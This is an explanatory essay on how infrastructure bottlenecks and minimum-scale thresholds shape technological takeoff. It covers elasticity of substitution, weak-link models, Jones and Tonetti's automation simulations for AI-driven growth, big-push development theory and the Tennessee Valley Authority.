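# Infrastructure Bottlenecks and Thresholds in Technological Takeoff

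## What it means for progress to wait on infrastructure

A technological takeoff is a period in which technological capability or economic output grows much faster than before. Development economists used the term in the 1950s for poor countries about to industrialise, and forecasters now use it for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a takeoff that begins with an AI able to do all of software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group estimates that this would take 1.5 years if a laboratory kept its usual allocation of computing and no regulation intervened.

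Estimates like that one depend on whether everything else the technology needs can keep up. A new technology seldom works alone. An electric motor needs a power station, for example, and a locomotive needs track. On one account of takeoff, progress stalls while some piece of infrastructure lags and jumps once it catches up, so a graph of progress looks like a staircase. If this is right, recent trends are a poor guide to future progress, because a slowdown or a jump may only reflect when something like a power line was finished.

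### Inputs, bottlenecks and thresholds

An input is anything used to make an output, as flour and oven time are used to make bread. The bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Clancy and Besiroglu discuss the standard example in *The Great Inflection?*, their 2023 debate about AI and economic growth: an assembly line on which some workers are fast and others slow. If each worker knows only one task, the slowest sets the pace for the whole line. But Clancy, an economist, points out that workers can retrain and help at the slow station, which eases the bottleneck.

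How much a bottleneck matters depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. Inputs are complements when production needs them together, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when one input cannot replace another at all and below 1 whenever the inputs are complements.

A threshold is a critical level at which the response to an input changes. The word has two meanings here that are easily confused. A minimum-scale threshold is the size below which a piece of infrastructure does not work or does not pay for itself, as with half a bridge. A feedback threshold is the point at which an improvement causes enough further improvement for growth to speed up by itself. *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1957) opens with an image that mixes the two. In a passage taken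 from a report on American foreign aid, it compares launching a country into self-sustaining growth to getting an aeroplane off the ground, because the craft must first pass a critical ground speed. The ground speed illustrates minimum scale, while "self-sustaining" describes feedback, and a country could plausibly reach the minimum scale without starting the feedback. Rosenstein-Rodan himself treats the minimum investment as necessary but not sufficient for success.

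A plateau is a period of little progress while an input lags, and a burst is the period of rapid progress after that input catches up. By the end of a plateau there is often an overhang, a stock of some other input that has built up unused and can be used as soon as the lagging input catches up.

### What sets infrastructure apart

Most inputs can be bought in small amounts and at short notice. A bakery that runs low on flour orders another sack. Rosenstein-Rodan, who used the term "social overhead capital" for power, transport and communications, gave the classic description of how infrastructure differs.

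Infrastructure comes in large units. A power station or a railway costs a lot to build and little to run, and because it has a minimum size, it usually has spare capacity in its early years. It also takes a long time to build and has to come before the factories that will use it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically waits on years of manufacturing and construction.

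Many users also share the same infrastructure. For Rosenstein-Rodan, its most important product is the investment opportunities it creates in other industries, so much of the benefit may go to people other than the builder. Infrastructure is also often useless until complete. A railway with one bridge missing carries no through traffic, and a power station needs lines to its customers. Rosenstein-Rodan applied the same point to whole countries, which he thought needed an irreducible minimum mix of public utilities before other industries could start. He estimated that these utilities would take 30 to 40 per cent of an underdeveloped country's total investment.

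He added that nobody can import the services of infrastructure. Computing is a partial exception, because a firm can rent a data centre on another continent and send its work there by cable. The data centre still needs power at its own location.

### The inputs that AI needs

The relevant inputs for AI are chips, electricity and data. Chips do the arithmetic for training a model and, later, for answering its users. Electricity powers the chips and their cooling. The model learns from data, which includes text, human demonstrations and the results of its own attempts at a task. "Compute" usually means the chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. The term can mislead because it treats these as one input, when each can run short separately.

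Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list data, chips, energy and sites for data centres among the possible bottlenecks to progress in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. They find it hard to tell which of these could stall progress for years and which would only slow it.

### A worked example

Suppose each chip needs one unit of power, so computing output equals the number of chips or the units of power, whichever is smaller. The number of chips doubles every period. There is enough power for 4 chips until a new power station opens in period 5 and raises the limit to 32.

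| Period | Chips | Chips that the power supply can run | Output | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Output doubles twice, stays flat in period 4, and then jumps fourfold. If the power station had opened one period later, output would have stayed flat for longer and then jumped eightfold, from 4 to 32.

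The jump only makes up for the growth lost during the wait. Output goes from 4 in period 3 to 16 in period 5, which is what two ordinary doublings would have given. Afterwards it doubles each period as it did before, so the wait doesn't raise long-run growth in this example.

The burst also depends on the overhang. In period 4, buyers kept doubling their stock of chips even though half of it had no power. If they had stopped at 4 chips and resumed doubling when the power arrived, output would have run 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16, with a plateau and a permanent delay but no burst.

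The jump in output in this example comes entirely from the power arriving all at once; there is no critical level of power that triggers it. If the supply had risen only from 4 to 5 in period 4, output would have been 5.

Real buyers sometimes behave like those in the table. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) uses the industry's term for AI chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use, and describes internal Amazon emails reported by Business Insider. Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion worth in each month that followed, while some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run them. Some of the equipment went into warehouses. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* adds that a single full rack can need up to 142 kilowatts, and cautions that the emails do not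 establish that all the racks are idle. Amazon describes keeping finished hardware close to where it will go as good practice. It may well be, because a firm that waits until the building is ready can lose its place in the queue for chips, but it is also how an overhang forms.

### Four premises

The table assumes a good deal. To argue from it that a real technology will advance in plateaus and bursts, one needs four premises:

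1. The inputs are complements.
2. The lagging input arrives in steps or has a critical level.
3. Investors cannot remove the shortage in advance.
4. The steps do not average out across many projects.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Chips and electricity are complements almost by physical necessity, since a chip without power computes nothing (although a more efficient chip does more with the same power). It is much less clear whether other inputs are complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether AI laboratories can replace computing with researchers' labour. The two are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model, which allows for the growing size of the most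 advanced systems. The same data thus support opposite answers, depending on what counts as a useful experiment.

Besiroglu, a researcher on the economics of computing, proposes a demanding test for claims that a resource will hold back growth. The resource must be vital to the economy, extremely hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that formidable efforts could not raise its supply by, say, a factor of ten. Many inputs that are in short supply today would fail this test over a decade but pass it over two years, which matters when the takeoff under discussion might last only 1.5 years.

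**Steps.** Suppose the same 28 units of extra power in the worked example had come evenly, so that the supply could run 4, 11, 18, 25 and then 32 chips. Output would have doubled every period, with no plateau or burst, even though power reached 32 in the same period as before. A plateau followed by a burst therefore requires more than an input that is scarce or slow to build. The supply must also come in large steps, or be useless below some level.

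If everyone can see a shortage coming, someone stands to profit by relieving it. Besiroglu expects investors to target the sectors that hold growth back, because these become more valuable the longer the shortage lasts. Rosenstein-Rodan had given a reason to doubt this, drawing on the economist Tibor Scitovsky. He argued that market prices reflect the current economy, whereas investments that take years to mature should be based on the economy as it will be by then. Futures markets might in principle provide information about future prices, but they do not exist for all goods, and Rosenstein-Rodan suspected that they cannot.

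AI in 2026 is an awkward case for both of them. Investors have seen the demand. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, as Singh reports, and its chief executive spoke of strong visibility into demand for computing through 2029. Yet Morgan Stanley estimated that American data-centre developers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, a shortfall of 34 per cent. The problem seems to be lead time, the time between ordering a piece of infrastructure and being able to use it. Foresight prevents a shortage only if it extends further ahead than the lead time and someone acts on it.

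Total output can grow steadily even when each site's output jumps. If a hundred data centres each go from nothing to full output on the day their power is connected, and those days are spread evenly over fifty months, total output rises by two data centres' worth a month. The total jumps only if many sites are waiting for the same thing or a few sites account for most of the output.

*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports figures from the analysts Sightline Climate. At least 16 gigawatts of American capacity was due to open in 2026 across 140 projects. The average project is therefore a little over a tenth of a gigawatt, which favours smooth growth in total capacity. But Sightline expected 30 to 50 per cent of the data centres planned for the year to be delayed or cancelled, mainly because of shortages of power and of electrical equipment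 such as transformers, which affected many sites. A shared shortage can delay many sites at once, but it produces a burst of new capacity only if it also ends for them all at once, which would not happen if the transformer shortage eased as factories expanded.

### Two rival pictures of takeoff

One rival view is that progress is steadily exponential, growing by about the same percentage each year, with little visible effect from bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Clancy points to a longer record, in which American output per person grew around 2 per cent a year for more than a century, through both electrification and the arrival of the computer. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" that give way at different times and so never add up to a visible step. The steady view is therefore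 roughly what the bottleneck account predicts if bottlenecks average out.

The other rival is a runaway feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Growth of this kind keeps speeding up without waiting for new outside input. But "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. The paper's rough estimate puts today's loop below the feedback threshold, though getting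 stronger.

A burst can look just like the start of a runaway while it is happening. In the worked example, an observer in period 5 sees output quadruple after a period of no growth, and might reasonably conclude that something fundamental has changed. The observer can tell the two apart only after the overhang is gone, when growth either falls back to its old rate or keeps rising.

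## Why the scarcest input limits the whole

In the worked example a chip without power did nothing, so output stopped growing as soon as the power supply did. Most pairs of inputs are less rigid. Economists describe the whole range with the constant-elasticity production function, which works for any value of σ, the elasticity of substitution. For two inputs X and Z, output Y is

Y = (a·X^r + (1 − a)·Z^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

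where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The name comes from the fact that σ stays the same however much there is of X and Z.

As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of the two inputs, as in the example of the chips and the power supply. At σ = 1, the function becomes X^a·Z^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Output is then zero without Z, but as long as there is some Z, more X always raises output. When σ is above 1, either input can produce something on its own. The table holds Z at 1, gives both inputs equal weight and raises X.

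| X | Output, σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent r is −1, and the function simplifies to Y = 2/(1/X + 1/Z). If Z stays at 1 while X grows, 1/X shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2 but never reaches it. Raising X from 1 to 10 increases output by 82 per cent, while a further hundredfold increase adds only 10 per cent.

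The elasticity of output with respect to X is the percentage change in output when X rises by one per cent and Z stays fixed. In this example it equals 1/(1 + X), so it falls from 0.5 at X = 1 to 0.09 at X = 10 and 0.001 at X = 1,000. Over the same range, the elasticity with respect to Z rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Someone with 1,000 units of X and one of Z should spend the next dollar on Z, because doubling Z raises output from 2.00 to 3.99, while doubling X barely changes it.

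In competitive markets, these elasticities also equal the inputs' shares of income. If σ is below 1, an input's share shrinks as it becomes more plentiful relative to the others. Economists can therefore use national accounts to look for complements.

The function has no critical level. Output flattens gradually as X increases relative to Z, so any burst in output must still come from a sudden increase in Z.

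### The O-ring model

A task done poorly can also hold back the others. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle took off in record cold, which made the seals brittle, as Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts.

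In Kremer's model, making a product requires many tasks, and the quality of each task is the fraction of the product's full value that is kept when a worker performs it. Output depends on these fractions multiplied together, so a single task at zero makes the product worthless. Ten tasks at 0.99 leave 90 per cent of the full value, but ten tasks at 0.9 leave only 35 per cent.

Kremer's model differs from having σ below 1, although both are called "weak links". Because qualities multiply, raising the quality of any task by one per cent raises output by one per cent, even if that task is already far ahead of the others. The gains stop only when quality reaches its maximum of 1. If 20 tasks all begin at 0.9, perfecting 19 of them raises output from 0.12 to 0.90, more than sevenfold. Quantity cannot make up for poor quality in Kremer's model, so ten careless welders do not equal one good one.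 A good worker also adds more to output when the other workers are good, which is why Kremer expected highly skilled people to end up in the same firms.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, uses the Challenger disaster to explain weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly and therefore limit the whole. His main example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) is the computer. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone must still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one.

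Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in the Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay.

### An economy made of tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links. It models production as a fixed list of tasks. Within a task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, so every task is essential. For example, farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the soil still has to be tilled.

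In this model, automating a task means that machines take it over from workers. Output doesn't jump when this happens, because firms switch when workers and machines cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity at the task rises with improvements in machines. A technology can therefore cross thousands of these small thresholds without causing a sudden jump in total output.

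Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, relying partly on studies of how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) replaces labour across the economy. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues argues for a mean estimate of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, which makes replacement easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ between tasks. These limits are compatible with 0.3, but also with other values.

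The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, an essential input's share of income should fall as the input becomes plentiful. The figures date from 2024, before the latest surge in spending on AI data centres.

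To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had to make a bolder assumption about which tasks firms automate next. They chose tasks with above-average labour costs. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Under this assumption, the data give a minimum for how much faster machines improve than workers.

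Jones and Tonetti also needed to know when tasks were automated, which no statistical office publishes, so they used a language model. OpenAI's Deep Research tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimated how much of each task machines performed in each decade. On average, its estimates for American private business put the share of tasks done by machines at about a third in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took on 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their January 2026 draft names it as the key weak link in their results.

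### Freezing automation in 1950

By these estimates, if machines had kept improving as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity here means total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. It grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and would have grown 1.0 percentage point more slowly without the new automation.

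The reason is the falling elasticity shown in the table. As machines improve at their fixed list of tasks, those tasks become cheap and further improvement matters less and less. In the frozen economy, capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, while the actual share that year was 42 per cent.

The 87 per cent is a lower bound if the assumptions hold, but it is sensitive to them. It falls to 57 per cent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with σ at 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen if automation had been frozen. The dating of automation matters even more. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate that the language model estimated, their minimum yearly lead over workers drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and freezing automation could have barely reduced productivity. Jones and Tonetti leave the entry for this case blank in their robustness table.

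### Perfecting most of the tasks

A simpler calculation avoids the historical data. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of income, and nothing else changes. Those tasks drop out of the production function, as 1/X did earlier, and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then use half of all paid labour, which is roughly a third of the economy, as a stand-in for all cognitive work. If AI made that work infinitely productive, output would rise by 19 per cent at σ = 0.3.

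If machines perfect 95 per cent of tasks, 1/(1 − s) is 20 and the factor is 20^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.3 the factor is about 3.6, which is a large gain but not an explosion. At σ = 0.5 it is 20, and at 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range, it is almost 1,100. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on σ, even when tasks are complements.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their old job. As in Clancy's assembly line, workers whose tasks disappear can help with the tasks that remain. Suppose people did all the tasks at the start, equally well, and then moved into the last 5 per cent. Each remaining task would have 20 times as much labour, and output would rise about 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Much of that movement has already happened if machines do 81 per cent of tasks today, and Jones and Tonetti allow for it in their full model. But the 3.6 figure alone understates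 how much output could rise when workers can change tasks.

### Two simulated futures

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti link automation to research. Part of output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. They simulate this loop first with machines improving as fast as they have in private business as a whole, and then with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

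| | Private-business pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over workers at a task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | income 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite income around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

Nothing becomes infinite in practice, of course. The date marks the point at which the model stops describing an economy.

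Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with one number, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode without a growing population. It is 0.95 at the private-business pace and 2.06 at the computer-industry pace. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes 40 years, because the tasks people still do limit growth until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

Those 40 years in the fast simulation start in 2020, and the simulation assumes that growth has already jumped to twice the usual American rate. If a similar jump came in 2030 instead, the explosion would move to about 2070.

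The published numbers have changed several times. In January, Jones and Tonetti put output only 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. Balsinde (2026), summarising their February talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts infinite income about two centuries away even if machines eventually do everything. The March version added the computer-industry simulation, which brought the date for infinite income forward to about 2060. In Jones's slides for a May talk, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a newer version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

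These revisions have not changed the qualitative claim that growth speeds up and weak links delay the large gains, but the length of the delay is much less certain. The March simulations use the same σ, and their results differ because they assume different rates of machine improvement.

### Could σ be higher in the long run?

Inputs become easier to substitute when people have time to reorganise production. In a finished data centre, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between chips and power is practically zero. Over several years, engineers can replace some of the power with better design, by making chips that do more arithmetic per unit of energy. An estimate of σ from year-to-year changes would miss this slower substitution.

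Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by letting firms in their model reorganise. Firms can find new ways to perform a task and can hand tasks to machines, so σ describes only the rigidity that remains. Raising σ to account for these changes would count them twice. But the model's list of tasks is fixed, so a firm cannot redesign its product to eliminate a slow step, which is one of the more obvious ways around a bottleneck.

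σ may not rise with time, either. *AI and Scale* (2026) models an elasticity between labour and AI that declines from above one to below one. It uses computer vision as its test case and projects automation at 23 per cent of firms, accounting for 60 per cent of employment, by 2035. If the model is right, AI replaces workers easily at first but less easily later, so early experience would understate the eventual bottleneck. Economy-wide estimates also don't settle σ for narrower activities such as AI research, where Whitfill and Wu's data supported treating the inputs as either substitutes or complements.

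### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it should change an AI optimist's mind. Coey argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have been familiar with its main components ten years ago.

One of Coey's objections is that the model draws new ideas from a single pool that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck. The elasticities support this, because once X is plentiful, nearly all the reward comes from improving Z. But companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and the estimates already include the results. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes research easier to aim than it used to be.

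Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of population. The model already includes machines that can replace a person at a task, so this would change only how fast such machines spread from one task to the next. The model counts a computer only where it does a whole task, so a nurse or an electrician gets no better at a task by using one. Coey suggests that leaving out this kind of help with bottleneck tasks may bias the model against fast growth.

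The March version appeared 18 days after Coey's post. Its computer-industry simulation partly answers the complaint that recent years contain new information, whether or not Jones and Tonetti intended it as a reply. It still has one pool of ideas and no separate loop for AI improving itself. Coey concedes that a critic needs to offer a rival model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers one in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

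The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Its author argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when learning began to carry over from one task to another. On this view, the automation data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect the change. The growth forecast also depends heavily on robots doing general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. The evidence for rapid progress is mostly about cognitive tasks, and the author simply claims that it extends to physical ones.

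Other economists doubt that even very capable AI would raise growth so quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which falls between the results of the two simulations.

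### Tasks that machines never take over

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually take over the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth first speeds up and then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth can explode or settle down depending on the strength of the feedback loop.

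At the private-business pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so anyone interested in the next few decades can leave the question open. At the computer-industry pace, however, they separate before 2060.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that such work may well stay with people but that expanding production does not require it. They disagree about which tasks belong on the list. When σ is below 1, every task on the list is essential by construction, so a task that the rest of the economy could do without should not be included. An economy of robot factories could grow very fast while childcare stayed slow, although childcare would take up a growing share of what people spend.

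The elasticity still matters once human labour is no longer the weak link, although the blog's author also argues that it does not. The same author expects weak links to remain after 2030, including limits on energy, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Electricity can then replace Z in the same function, and σ still determines how much a shortage limits output. Unlike people's skills, which improve gradually, the supply of electricity at a given site can rise in large steps.

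## When infrastructure pays only above a minimum size

A power station needs enough customers to cover its cost, but many of them may not set up nearby until power is available. With too few customers, the station is below its minimum-scale threshold and loses money. Economists developed the theory of such thresholds while asking whether a whole poor country could get stuck below one.

Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, considered a region where about a quarter of the population had little or no useful work. He imagined moving 20,000 of these people into a large shoe factory. Their total wages could buy most of the factory's output, but they would spend some of the money on food, clothes and housing, so much of the output would go unsold. If a million people instead went into a range of industries making the things workers buy,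 they would be each other's customers. He therefore wanted to plan the region's new industry as if it were one huge firm.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989) puts the argument into mathematics and shows that it needs another assumption. If a factory helps other factories only through the profits its shareholders spend, then a factory that loses money shrinks the market for all the others. In that case, if the first factory would lose money, so would the hundredth, and the economy has only one possible outcome. For there to be two possible outcomes, a factory must help the others even while it loses money. It can do so by paying higher wages than farms do, or by sharing the cost of a railway.

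### Ten factories and a railway

Suppose a railway line costs 60 to build and nothing to run. Each of ten possible factories would gain 7 from it, after the factory's own costs but before any charge for using the line.

| Factories using the line | Total gain | Total gain minus the cost of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −53 |
| 5 | 35 | −25 |
| 8 | 56 | −4 |
| 9 | 63 | 3 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 |

The line covers its cost only if at least nine of the ten factories use it, so nobody builds it unless they expect that many users, even though all ten together would leave a surplus of 10. Each factory that joins brings the line closer to paying for itself, but its owner has no reason to count that benefit to the others.

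This economy can avoid getting stuck if the railway line is built first. Each factory would then gain from using the line whatever the others did, so all ten would come. A railway company that understood this could build the line, charge each factory 6.50 and collect 65. The economy can get stuck if factories take as long to build as the line, because everyone must then commit money before knowing what the others will do. In that case, nobody building is a stable outcome, since a factory is useless without a line and a line without factories loses 60. Everybody building is also stable.

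### The conditions for two stable outcomes

In the railway model of Murphy and colleagues, the standoff can continue even after the railway opens. Each sector can use craft methods, which need no railway, or a factory, which must ship its goods by rail. A factory worker produces g times as much as a craft worker, and the share of the price left after wages is m = 1 − 1/g. If the country has L units of labour, its income is L when every sector uses craft methods and gL when every sector has a factory. A factory's sales rise with that income. A factory costs F1 to set up in some sectors and a larger amount, F2, in the others. The railway costs R per sector.

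"Everybody builds" is a stable outcome if

m·g·L − F2 > R

The left side is what a factory in a dearer sector has left once the whole country has industrialised. The railway can charge every factory up to that amount, which must cover its cost. "Nobody builds" is also stable if

m·L − F1 < 0

A lone factory loses money even in a cheaper sector with free trains, because its customers are still poor. The model also assumes that the cheaper sectors could never pay for the rail line by themselves.

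Suppose g = 2, so m = 0.5, and let L = 100, F1 = 55, F2 = 60 and R = 30. In the industrial economy, income is 200 and a factory keeps 100 after wages. In the sectors with the higher set-up cost, that leaves 40, more than the 30 needed for the railway. In the craft economy, income is 100 and a factory would keep only 50 after wages, too little to recover even the lower set-up cost of 55. The same people with the same technology can end up in either economy. Subsidising the railway alone might therefore leave it without customers.

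The "nobody builds" outcome depends on customers at home being poor. Murphy and colleagues consider shared infrastructure important even in a country completely open to trade, but an exporter's sales don't depend on whether other firms in its country have industrialised. In an open economy, the failure to build would need another cause, such as the timing problem of the ten factories.

A worthwhile line can also fail because the railway has to charge every factory the same price. Suppose five of the ten factories would gain 9 each from the line and the other five would gain 5 each, so the total gain is still 70. At a price of 5, all ten factories use the line and the railway collects 50. At a price of 9, only five use it and the railway collects 45. Neither amount covers the cost of 60, so nobody builds the line, however optimistic they are.

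Infrastructure that would lose money on its own can pay if the builder also owns property that gains value from it. Rosenstein-Rodan retells an example from the economist Allyn Young, in which a company buys the land and houses along a proposed Tube line. Fares alone would not cover the cost of the line, but fares plus the rise in property values would. Young doubted that such gains should count, since property loses value in the districts that people leave. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that farmland in Eastern Europe would not lose value when its surplus workers left.

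### Thresholds in skill

Both papers count training as infrastructure. A firm that trains workers may lose them to a competitor because, as Rosenstein-Rodan put it, "There are no mortgages on workers". *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development* (Azariadis and Drazen, 1990) presents a model in which returns to skill jump once the stock of skill passes a critical level. Below that level, training earns too little to be worth a young person's time, so the next generation starts out just as unskilled. Above it, training pays and skill accumulates. Economies with similar technology can therefore settle at different incomes.

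Escape may be harder than this model implies. *経済発展と低開発の罠*, a Japanese study of development traps, adds learning effects and losses to the training in the model and finds that time spent on training no longer guarantees escape.

A threshold can arise without such a jump. In *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth* (1990), returns to skill rise with the stock of skill until that stock becomes large, which is enough to produce two stable outcomes, one with little skill and one with a lot. Ciccone and Matsuyama (1996) derive a threshold from specialist suppliers, whose numbers keep growing if an economy starts with enough of them.

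### How to recognise a real threshold

A jump is not sufficient for a trap either. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) shows this with two versions of a textbook growth model. Suppose a country settles at 4 units of capital per person if it saves little and at 16 if it saves a lot, and it starts saving a lot once its capital passes a certain level. If that level is 6, a country that starts at 1 climbs to 4 and stays there. If the level is 3, the same country passes it on the way to 4, starts saving more and carries on to 16. The jump in saving is equally large in both cases, but the country needs help to reach 16 only in the first. In the second, its growth would speed up suddenly at 3, which an observer could easily mistake for an escape from a trap.

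A real threshold exists only if the same people, technology and natural advantages can produce two stable outcomes. Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues apply this definition to households in *Poverty Traps*. Someone who would be poor from any starting point needs regular support, whereas a single large transfer can lift someone stuck below a threshold out of poverty.

Researchers rarely see the same country reach both outcomes, so they look for a temporary push with a lasting effect. A lasting effect is weaker evidence of a threshold than it seems, because a dam keeps producing electricity after the subsidy ends and an economy can take decades to return to where it was.

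### The Tennessee Valley

In 1933 the United States Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, to modernise one of the poorest parts of the country. The TVA built dams, roads and a 650-mile navigation canal, and sold cheap electricity within the region. At its peak in the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth about 10 per cent of a typical household's income. In 1959 Congress made the power system finance itself, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

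Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, used this history to test for a threshold. Congress had considered creating more authorities like the TVA, but the bills failed because of political infighting. Kline and Moretti compared the TVA's 163 counties with 828 counties that six of these authorities would have covered. After adjustment for 38 characteristics measured in 1920 and 1930, the two groups had grown at similar rates between 1900 and 1940. Comparisons with the rest of the South and the rest of the country gave much the same results.

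Between 1940 and 1960, farm employment grew 11.9 percentage points a decade faster in the TVA counties than in the comparison counties, and manufacturing employment grew 9.7 points faster. From 1960 to 2000, farm employment grew 16.6 points a decade slower, which more than reversed the earlier gain. But manufacturing employment grew 3.2 points a decade faster, long after the subsidy had ended.

That looks like a region that has crossed a threshold, but it could also be one that is adjusting slowly. To test this, Kline and Moretti estimated how strongly existing manufacturing jobs attract more of them. A threshold would require the attraction to be much stronger around some critical density of jobs. They found that a 10 per cent rise in density increased the demand for workers by 4 to 4.7 per cent a decade later, and they could not detect a difference in this effect between counties with few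 manufacturing jobs and counties with many. If the effect is the same at every density, their model has only one stable outcome, and the region will eventually return to it.

Kline and Moretti estimate that the programme was still worth its cost, with benefits of at least $23.8 billion and costs of $17.3 billion. The net gain came from the infrastructure itself, which made manufacturing more productive. Factories also gained from being near one another, but losses in the places where the jobs would otherwise have gone cancelled out that gain, much as Young had feared for houses along the Tube.

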